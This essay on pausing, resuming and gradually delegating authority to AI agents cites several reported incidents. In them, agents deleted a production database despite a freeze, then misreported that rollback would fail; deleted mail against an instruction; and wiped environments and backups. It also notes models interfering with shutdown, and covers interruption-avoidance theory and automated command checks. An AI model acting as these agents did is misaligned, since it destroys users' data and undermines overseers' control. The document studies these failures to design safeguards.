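When a user presses pause, the agent may be in the middle of a step. Feng and colleagues ask whether it should then abort immediately, finish the step or roll back. The best choice depends on the step. The agent can abandon a search at once because an unfinished search does no harm. It should also abandon a mass deletion of messages at once, because continuing would delete more of them. If it has just sent a payment for a ticket, it should wait for the reply before halting, because otherwise nobody knows whether the user has the ticket.

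A safe stopping point is a moment when every request has been answered and the saved state matches what has happened outside the agent. In the trip, these moments fall between the steps. A developer can create more of them by dividing long steps. For example, an agent that deletes 500 messages in one command has no safe stopping point until it finishes, but deleting them in batches of ten gives it 49 along the way.

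Pausing an agent can't call back requests or orders it has already sent. *Panic Stop*, the documentation for a small agent project called GoClaw, lists network requests already sent among the limits of its emergency stop. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications firm whose agent kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Halting the agent did not bring back the technicians already on their way.

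The saved state has to contain more than a list of finished steps. For the trip, it should include the flight's booking reference and price, the hotel hold and its deadline, the remaining steps, and the limits and approvals the user has given. A record of the conversation is a poor substitute because it may omit what the airline or the hotel did. Anthropic documents a restart command for Claude in shared chat channels that replaces the session with a fresh one. In a thread, the new session reads the thread's history. That may be enough for answering questions, but an agent booking a trip would also have to check its bookings after a restart.

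The most expensive mistake on resuming is to pay twice. Software can prevent this by giving each payment its own identifier:

1. Before paying, the software creates an identifier and writes it to the saved state.
2. It sends the identifier to the airline with the payment request.
3. When the airline replies, the software saves the booking reference.

If the computer crashes between steps 2 and 3, the saved state contains a payment with no result. The airline may have charged the card, or the request may never have arrived. When the agent resumes, the software repeats the request with the same identifier. If the airline has already taken the money, it recognizes the identifier and returns the original booking. Programmers call such a request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

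This works only if the airline's system supports it. It also fails if the language model writes a new request with a new identifier, so ordinary program code should manage the identifiers. If the user may no longer want the flight, the software should only check with the airline whether the original request went through, since repeating it could buy the ticket.

A compensating action makes up for an earlier action without erasing it. Canceling a $400 flight is an example if the user gets only $340 back. Compensating actions can cost money or fail, so an agent needs permission for them as it does for any other action. The order of actions also matters, so an agent that changes a flight should secure the new seat before it cancels the old one.

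Some losses fall on people who never used the agent, and refunding its user does not compensate them. One example is the waitlist case that Bonk (2026) reported in August in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

Wang and colleagues point out that an operation can be undone only if it preserved what is needed to reverse it. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Adding an undo button later could not have helped, but requiring the agent to move files to the recycle bin instead of deleting them would have.

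### What resuming requires

Suppose the user returns to the paused trip the next morning. Overnight, the room's price has risen to $340, and she has booked a different hotel. An agent that simply continued with step 4 would pay for a second room.

Before resuming, the agent has to check anything that may have changed, which here means the hold, the price, the flight times and the user's calendar. It should treat facts learned before the pause as out of date until it has checked them, at least where the next step is costly.

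The agent then has to take account of what the user did herself. The new hotel completes step 4, but the agent still has to release the old hold. Whether it should also learn something about her tastes is less clear. The agent can't tell from a single takeover whether she prefers to stay near the station, the new hotel was cheaper, or a colleague recommended it. It could ask her, or store the choice as one example among others, as Maes and Kozierok's agents did. It can do neither if she booked somewhere it can't see.

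Finally, the agent has to decide whether her earlier approvals still hold. If she approved a $300 room for those dates, the approval shouldn't cover a $340 room or another night. It is reasonable for an approval to lapse when the price, date, recipient or purpose changes. The agent should also ask again after a long pause, because she may have forgotten what she agreed to. Stricter rules produce more approval prompts, which have the drawbacks that Horvitz included in his calculation.

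### Experiments with changed instructions

Two recent studies interrupted language models partway through a task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) used 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. They gave an agent an incomplete or mistaken request, waited until the agent was 60% of the way through the task, and then sent a message that added a requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a condition. The agent was counted as successful if it met the final request.

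When the message added a requirement, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 55% of tasks, and the weakest in less than a quarter. Without the message, the models succeeded in 8% to 13% of tasks. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. The agents seem to have built on their earlier work, because in tasks where they succeeded both with and without the message, all six models took slightly fewer actions on average with it. Each model had only one to five tasks that it completed without the message but failed with it.

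In a typical failure, the agent was using a map to compare walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the route before it answered. A travel agent that acknowledged a new date but kept the old hotel hold would make the same kind of mistake.

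Zou and colleagues also spread the missing information over as many as three messages. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with all three. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three, which they interpret as later updates interfering with earlier ones. But that drop is a single task out of 165, so it is weak evidence.

The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The study compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the message and so lacked information they needed. Comparing them with agents that had the whole request from the start would be fairer, because it would show how much harm the interruption itself causes. No message told an agent to halt or undo anything, so the results apply to redirecting an agent, not stopping one.

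Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models while they were still reasoning about math and programming problems. They tried three kinds of interruption:

- A hard interrupt cut off the reasoning and forced the model to answer. Accuracy generally rose the later the cut came, so a partial answer was often worth having. But after an early cut, some models went on reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times longer.
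- A soft interrupt asked the model to hurry. On harder problems, some models gave up reasoning and answered wrongly at once. This accounted for more than 90% of the new errors.
- An update changed the problem. Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the update came late. About 80% of the errors arose because the model doubted the new information and failed to use it.

Adding brief guidance to the update partly fixed the third problem. It removed the loss on two easier sets of math problems and reduced it on the harder math and programming problems.

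The study used single questions with no actions to reverse, and its main results come from three fairly small open models. Wu and colleagues could not run the same test on closed commercial models, whose interfaces don't let outsiders insert text partway through the reasoning. The study is still a warning to designers, since it suggests that the timing and wording of an interruption can affect the quality of the work that follows.

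### Pauses in software and pauses in words

A model can break a pause requested in words, such as "don't do anything until I say so", just as it can break any other typed rule. Separate software can enforce a pause by refusing to carry out any action the model requests. In two well-known incidents, the pause was only a typed instruction.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions. By SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live data because the development and production versions of the application shared one database, which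 Lemkin's team had not realized.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked at empty query results, but that may not be the real reason. It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself. The product itself, and not only the agent, should show users what they can undo.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit's current documentation says the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while a published application uses its own. This separation is a better safeguard than another warning because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. It protects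 live data, though the agent can still damage the development database.

Rollback can repair that damage, but it isn't selective. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers the user's own edits as well as the agent's, along with database changes and the conversation. A user who rolls back one bad action may also lose an afternoon of good work.

The second incident, in February 2026, involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting mail anyway. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone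 and had to run to her computer.

Yue's instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when that space fills up, the agent compresses the older material. Yue said that her instruction disappeared in this process. Willison (2026) describes screenshots of the agent preparing to trash everything from before February 15 that was not on its list of messages to keep.

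Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a message in which the agent told Yue that it had trashed and archived hundreds. If so, she could probably have recovered many of them. The agent also reported that it had saved her instruction as a permanent rule in its memory file. A rule in that file survives compression, but the model can still break it.

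OpenClaw did have a stop command that the software enforced. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, it responded only to "/stop" and six single words, such as "stop" and "abort", each sent alone. The change added phrases such as "stop openclaw" and made the software ignore exclamation marks at the end. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue told the agent to stop in two wordings, and that readers later pointed out that a plain "stop" would have worked. Her messages probably went to the model as ordinary conversation.

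According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the model by default receives such a message only after the actions already in progress have finished. If one of those actions is a command to trash a whole inbox, the message arrives too late. Users can choose a setting that makes any new message abort the current work.

The list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* has grown to about twenty in English, with equivalents in other languages. It includes "please stop" but not "please stop deleting my mail". Someone watching their mail disappear can't be expected to remember the right phrase. A stop button in the chat window would be easier to use, and OpenClaw's web interface has one. The same page tells users to ask the agent to end certain background processes, so stopping those still depends on the agent.

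Even a well-designed stop button is useless if the agent acts before anyone can press it. Wang and colleagues describe a Cursor coding agent that deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that the company had issued for managing domain names but that also allowed deletions. Only a limit set beforehand, or a backup the agent couldn't reach, would have saved the data.

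### When a learning agent avoids interruption

If an agent that learns from experience treats each interruption as a sign that it did badly, it may learn to do whatever makes interruptions less likely. It could make fewer mistakes, but it could also hide what it is doing or act before the user has time to react.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They wanted an agent that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their condition. An interruption switches the agent from its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) to an interruption policy, such as doing nothing. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the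 policy that would earn the most reward if it were never interrupted again. Under that policy, the agent gains nothing by disabling or pressing the stop button.

Whether an agent meets the condition depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both add the reward for the current action to an estimate of what will follow:

- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the action the agent actually takes next
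- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best action available next

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It is 1 in this example.

Suppose a travel-booking agent can either show the user a review page before paying or skip it. The page includes a final price check, so an uninterrupted booking earns 10 points with the page and 9 without it. A halted booking earns nothing, and the user halts half of the bookings she reviews. With Sarsa, the estimated value of showing the page is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. That is less than 9, so the agent learns to skip the page and the user loses her chance to halt the booking. Q-learning uses only the value of the best next action, which is to pay, so the estimated value of showing the page is 10 and the agent keeps showing it.

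Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a small change. The modified Sarsa updates its value estimates using the action the agent would have chosen, even if an interruption forced a different one. They also proved that an idealized learner, which no real computer could run, can be made safely interruptible in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

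The result rests on assumptions that don't fit every product. The agent must keep exploring, so interruptions can't always take effect while it learns. In the formal model, the probability that an interruption works starts below 1 and rises towards 1, but users want a pause button to work from the first day. The interruption must also change only what the agent does. If a user who is annoyed at having to step in gives a low rating, that rating enters the reward and the agent can learn from the interruption.

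Language-model agents usually learn by other methods, and mostly before they reach the user, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover them. If a developer trained a model on interrupted tasks and scored each one as a failure, the model could acquire the same incentive as the Sarsa agent. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) summarizes Orseau and Armstrong's remedy roughly as updating the agent as if it had received the reward it expected. A developer could imitate this by not scoring interrupted tasks.

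But then the agent would also learn nothing from the user's reason for interrupting. If she halted the booking because the hotel was too far from the station, the agent should learn that she wants a closer hotel without learning to avoid being halted. A designer can achieve this by recording her correction as an example of what she wants and giving the interruption no score.

In some tests, language models have not complied with shutdown, for example by interfering with the mechanism meant to switch them off. Separate software can stop a model without its cooperation, as long as the model has no permission to change that software.

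## Extending an agent's authority step by step

A user who can stop an agent can risk letting it do more, but still has to decide how much more and when. Gradual handover means that the user extends the agent's authority in steps, as the agent builds a track record and the user comes to understand it better.

Extending an agent's authority is different from improving its predictions. A mail agent may become much better at predicting where messages belong while its user still approves every move. A user who is tired of prompts may also let the agent archive mail by itself, although its predictions are no better than last month. A do-it threshold makes the two changes harder to tell apart, because an agent that becomes more confident acts alone more often without the user changing any setting. Improvement can be a good reason to extend an agent's authority, but somebody should still make that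 decision.

### The argument for going by steps

The argument for gradual handover has four premises:

1. The agent's record so far predicts what it will do next.
2. The user sees that record.
3. The user's understanding of the agent grows along with the record.
4. The user can withdraw the authority again.

If all four hold, the user allows each new kind of action only after seeing the agent do well, and can reverse that decision if it proves wrong. Early mistakes do little harm because the agent can't yet do anything serious. Users who grant full authority on the first day save more time, but may discover the agent's weaknesses by losing something. Never extending the agent's authority is safer, but leaves the user doing much of the work.

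### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the mail agent makes a mistake with probability p each time it acts, and one action has no effect on the next. The probability that it gets n actions right in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

Even an unreliable agent can have a lucky run. The user therefore needs to know how high p could be before a clean run of that length would be implausible. A common convention is to draw the line at a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate:

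p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n actions without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 error-free actions, the error rate could still be as high as 5%, because an agent that errs one time in 20 gets through 60 actions without a mistake about 4.6% of the time. After 300 error-free actions, the limit falls to 1%.

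The table applies this rule to four kinds of action. The acceptable error rates and the volumes are invented.

| Action | Highest error rate the user accepts | Clean actions needed | How often the action comes up | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing newsletters | 5% | 60 | 10 a day | 6 days |
| Archiving routine mail | 1% | 300 | 20 a day | 15 days |
| Deleting mail permanently | 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 a day | 20 months |
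| Paying invoices | 0.1% | 3,000 | 10 a month | 25 years |

An agent's good record can justify the early steps within weeks, but it can hardly ever justify handing over actions that are both rare and costly. The user has to rely on other protections for those actions, such as a cap on payments or a delay during which a payment can still be canceled.

The user has to count all of an agent's mistakes, including those made before a clean streak. An agent that errs one time in 20 will eventually get 60 actions right in a row. On average this takes about 414 actions, or three weeks at 20 a day, and the agent will make about 20 mistakes along the way. A record with a single mistake is still useful, but it has to be longer. With one error in n actions, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the user needs about 470 actions, instead of 300 with no errors, to be equally sure that the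 rate is below 1%.

### When the record is a poor guide

The 3/n rule assumes that the agent's future actions will be like its past ones. Suppose 290 of its 300 clean actions involved newsletters and only ten involved letters from clients. Ten clean actions are too few to rule out that it mishandles a quarter of client letters. Easy tasks are often the most common, so they can make up most of a long clean record. A user should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of action.

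Replacing the model has a similar effect. The old model performed the 300 clean actions, and the new one may fail on messages that the old one handled well, even if it is better on average. A developer can test the new model on old messages and compare its choices with what the user did. Without such a test, it is safer for the agent to go back to suggestions for a while. That requires the developer to tell users when the model changes.

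The agent's surroundings can change too. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent followed her instruction for weeks on a small inbox, then broke it on a large one. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live system for something it could safely delete, and erased the site and a database that held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had over-relied on the agent and removed the safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

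People who deal with an agent may also learn how to exploit it. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a Claude agent ran a vending business. Over three weeks, people talked it into giving away goods and setting prices at zero, until the business went broke. A clean record from the agent's first few days would not have reliably predicted its behavior in the third week.

Finally, an agent's record includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If a user notices half of the agent's mistakes, 300 actions with no recorded mistakes are compatible with an error rate of 2%.

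### How users extend authority in practice

Few users are likely to do this arithmetic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of what they do instead. It analyzes how people used the company's Claude Code, whose default settings at the time required the user to approve each action.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

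The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the model may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

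Anthropic interprets the overall pattern as a sign that users trust the agent more as they gain experience with it. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The length of the longest turns is consistent with this interpretation. In early October 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by January 2026 that cutoff had risen to more than 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, as one would expect if users were slowly gaining confidence. Anthropic notes that more ambitious tasks and product improvements could also have contributed.

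But the same figures could reflect fading attention. Users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt the agent to change anything, so interruptions could rise even if people watched less closely. Many interruptions also weren't corrections. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of them. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The technology news site The Decoder interpreted the figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

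Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If mistakes matter most on complex tasks, this is the opposite of how gradual handover should work. One explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

The study compares users with different amounts of experience, who may also differ in other ways. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and some people who had bad experiences may have quit early. To tell whether experienced users had good reason to trust the agent or were just paying less attention, the researchers would have needed to know how many mistakes it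 made and how many of them users caught.

Some developers hand over authority to an agent without trusting it much. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing the code. James Andersen, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, blamed pressure to deliver faster. If he is right, agents gain authority because their users are short of time, regardless of how well the agents have performed.

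### Habitual approval and the change of default

Six months after the autonomy study, Anthropic published stronger evidence that users stop paying attention, to help justify changing Claude Code's default. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can still choose manual approval.

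Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in this change. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision by noting that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. However, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Some may have changed their minds or preferred another approach, but the rejections suggest that people think more carefully about a plan for the whole task than about a single command.

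Many users had already arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Such rules can be much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission prompts, which gave the agent wide authority in a single step.

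Anthropic then tested how well people review prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

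The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people who could lose their own data. The experiment also used obviously dangerous commands. A user may be better than an automated check at noticing an action that is normally safe but wrong for a particular project, but the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because auto mode was optional at the time and the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

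Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to argue strongly against relying on constant prompts to catch dangerous commands. It is a weaker argument against asking at all, since the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people would pay more attention to each prompt if there were fewer. But 17% is already low, so fewer prompts would probably not be enough.

The experiment also suggests caution about records that users compile themselves. If a user notices only 13.6% of an agent's mistakes, the agent could have an error rate of about 7% and still complete 300 actions without the user noticing a mistake.

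Under the new default, a new user's agent starts with wide authority and no record with that user, instead of gaining authority gradually. Anthropic relies on its own tests and its experience with many other users, which are better evidence about dangerous commands in general than any one person could collect. But this evidence doesn't help new users understand what the agent does badly in their own work, and the default gives them fewer chances to find out. The design includes one way to withdraw authority. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

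Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. After months of automatic approval, they may be out of practice.

### Whether the user can take the task back

A user can usually withdraw an agent's authority by changing a setting, but the agent may keep the data it already has. Wang and colleagues cite Microsoft Copilot, which continued to return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private.

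When an agent's authority is withdrawn, somebody else also has to do the task. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation erodes the skill this requires. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. In both, an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one tends to overshoot, so the process swings back and forth around the target. Because skills deteriorate without use, an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner. Yet people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and handling that takes more skill than normal operation.

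Operators who have only been watching also know less about the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Similarly, if a programmer takes over from a coding agent after it has changed 40 files, they first have to find out what it changed.

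Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch effectively for rare failures. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also respond to approval prompts without noticing what they are approving.

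Her argument directly challenges the third premise of gradual handover, that the user's understanding grows with the agent's record. A long, good record may instead leave the user less able to supervise the agent. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned by controlling plants manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Similarly, many people who supervise coding agents today learned to program before such agents existed.

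In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz apply Bainbridge's argument to AI assistants. They observe that very little is known about how handing over parts of a job affects the skills needed for it.

Some recent evidence from colonoscopy suggests that doctors may lose skill when they use AI routinely. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while they examine the bowel. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study that compared doctors' unassisted examinations before and after they began using AI routinely. The share of these examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez considers this only a signal of possible skill loss, because something else may have changed between the two periods.

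*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
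| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's results after the software was removed differed significantly from its results before. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last period.

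Neither study closely tests Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors still examined patients themselves and so kept practicing. A person who hands an entire task to an agent gets no practice, so any loss of skill could be greater.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. The user of a mail agent could similarly sort a random sample of messages by hand and compare the results with the agent's choices. This would keep the user in practice and test the agent. If the user checked 60 messages chosen at random from several thousand and found no mistakes, the 3/n rule would put the agent's error rate for the whole set at no more than about 5%. The checking would take some of the time the agent was meant to save. But Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, might require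 the greatest investment in training their operators.

### Authority that nobody decided to give

Gradual handover also assumes that someone decides what the agent may do. But an agent that works through a person's account may inherit all of that person's permissions on its first day. This apparently happened in the December 2025 Kiro outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

Engineers had allowed the agent Kiro to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable".

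Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon also denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in the company.

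A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, but that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The spokesperson called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". TechTarget noted that Amazon had neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

Amazon may be right about the cause, but its explanation makes the outage a clearer example of skipping steps in extending an agent's authority. By the company's account, the permissions came with the engineer's role and were wider than expected. Nobody had looked at Kiro's record and decided it was ready for them. A company gives an engineer broad permissions because of that person's training and experience, which an agent doesn't acquire by using the same account. Wang and colleagues classify the outage as an overextension of delegated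 authority, in which permissions granted for one purpose carry over into other activities.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A second reviewer would add some protection, but could fall into the habit of approving everything.

One way to extend an agent's authority gradually is to give it its own account, with few permissions at first and an expiry date on each one. An engineer could start by letting the agent read a system's logs, then let it restart a service once it had diagnosed enough problems correctly. The engineer would never give the account permission to delete the environment.

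## People who want different amounts of delegation

Two people with equally reliable agents may want to delegate different amounts. One is ready to hand over her invoices, while the other would rather pay every bill himself, however good the agent's record. Under the fourth principle, a design should serve both.

Wishes about delegation differ in three ways:

- Between people: one user hands over the whole inbox and another hands over nothing.
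- Between tasks: the same user lets an agent file newsletters but answers her sister's letters herself.
- Between moments: she welcomes a suggestion on a quiet morning and resents the same suggestion an hour before a deadline.

One delegation setting for everybody doesn't account for the differences between people. Letting each user choose a setting solves that problem, but a single fixed setting still doesn't account for the difference between a newsletter and a letter from a lawyer, or for how busy the user is.

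Schiaffino and Amandi (2004), in *User–Interface Agent Interaction*, surveyed 42 people about software agents. Of these, 40% wanted an agent that stayed in the background until they called it, 48% wanted it to take part only in certain situations, and 12% wanted an active collaborator. Nobody would always let an agent act alone, but 45% would let it act alone if they knew exactly what it was going to do. An interruption was acceptable to 76% if it was important and relevant to them, while 10% didn't mind interruptions at all and 14% would not tolerate any. Most people (90%) would forgive more mistakes from a new agent than from one they had used for a long time.

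Some participants knew only the assistants in Microsoft Office, and the sample was small. The finding that 70% of inexperienced users wanted a background agent, for instance, comes from about ten people.

### Doing the work, leading it and deciding

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary user called Maya. She approves an agent's reply to her landlord with one tap, but hesitates when the same agent offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication schedule based on the previous night's readings.

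It would be easy to conclude that Maya needs a high autonomy setting for letters and a low one for medication. But an agent can take over three separate parts of a task. It can carry out the work, it can lead the work by noticing what needs doing and proposing the next step, and it can decide, by committing the user to something without asking. Suppose Maya's wishes are these (the details are invented):

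| | Reply to the landlord | Change of medication |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the work | The agent writes and sends the email | The agent collects the readings and keeps the log |
| Leading it | Maya says when to reply and what to say | The agent watches for patterns and raises them with her |
| Deciding | The agent sends the email without showing it to her | Maya and her doctor decide, and the agent changes nothing |

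Maya wants the agent to take the lead on her medication but leave the decisions to her. She wants to take the lead on the letter herself, and she doesn't need to see the result. Turning up a dial that runs from "ask me about everything" to "do everything" gives the agent both more initiative and more authority to decide. If she turns it up so that the agent will point out a pattern in her readings, she also moves it closer to changing her dose. A separate dial for each task doesn't help, because the conflict arises within a single task.

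The five user roles that Feng and colleagues describe fit only one of Maya's two tasks. She could be an approver for her medication, since an approver lets the agent lead and reserves certain actions. None of the roles fits the letter, where she directs the work but waives the final check. She needs one control for what the agent may start or propose and another for what it may commit her to.

### What 289 adults would hand over

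Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. They described 45 uses of AI agents, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one randomly chosen use from every area. This produced 2,601 judgments and let the researchers compare what the same person wanted in different areas. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The scale ran from none (0) to all (4).

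| Area | One of the five uses | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practicing a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting lights and heating | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Canceling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
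| Creative work | Editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

The averages are close together and fall in the order most people would guess, but they hide large disagreements. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 18.7% were "none". A finance agent built for the average answer of 2.07 would annoy both groups.

Wheeler and colleagues then examined what predicted how much automation people wanted. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. With other factors held constant, people wanted almost half a point more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. They also wanted more if they would let the AI take the lead, had already used AI for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that handing over the task would make life less fulfilling. Privacy concerns varied a good deal between areas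 but did not predict how much automation people wanted once the model included the other factors.

The survey result for trust doesn't show that raising trust would make people delegate more. Respondents said how much they trusted an AI agent to complete the task for them, which is very close to saying whether they would let it, and they answered both questions within minutes of each other.

The researchers also concluded that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming.

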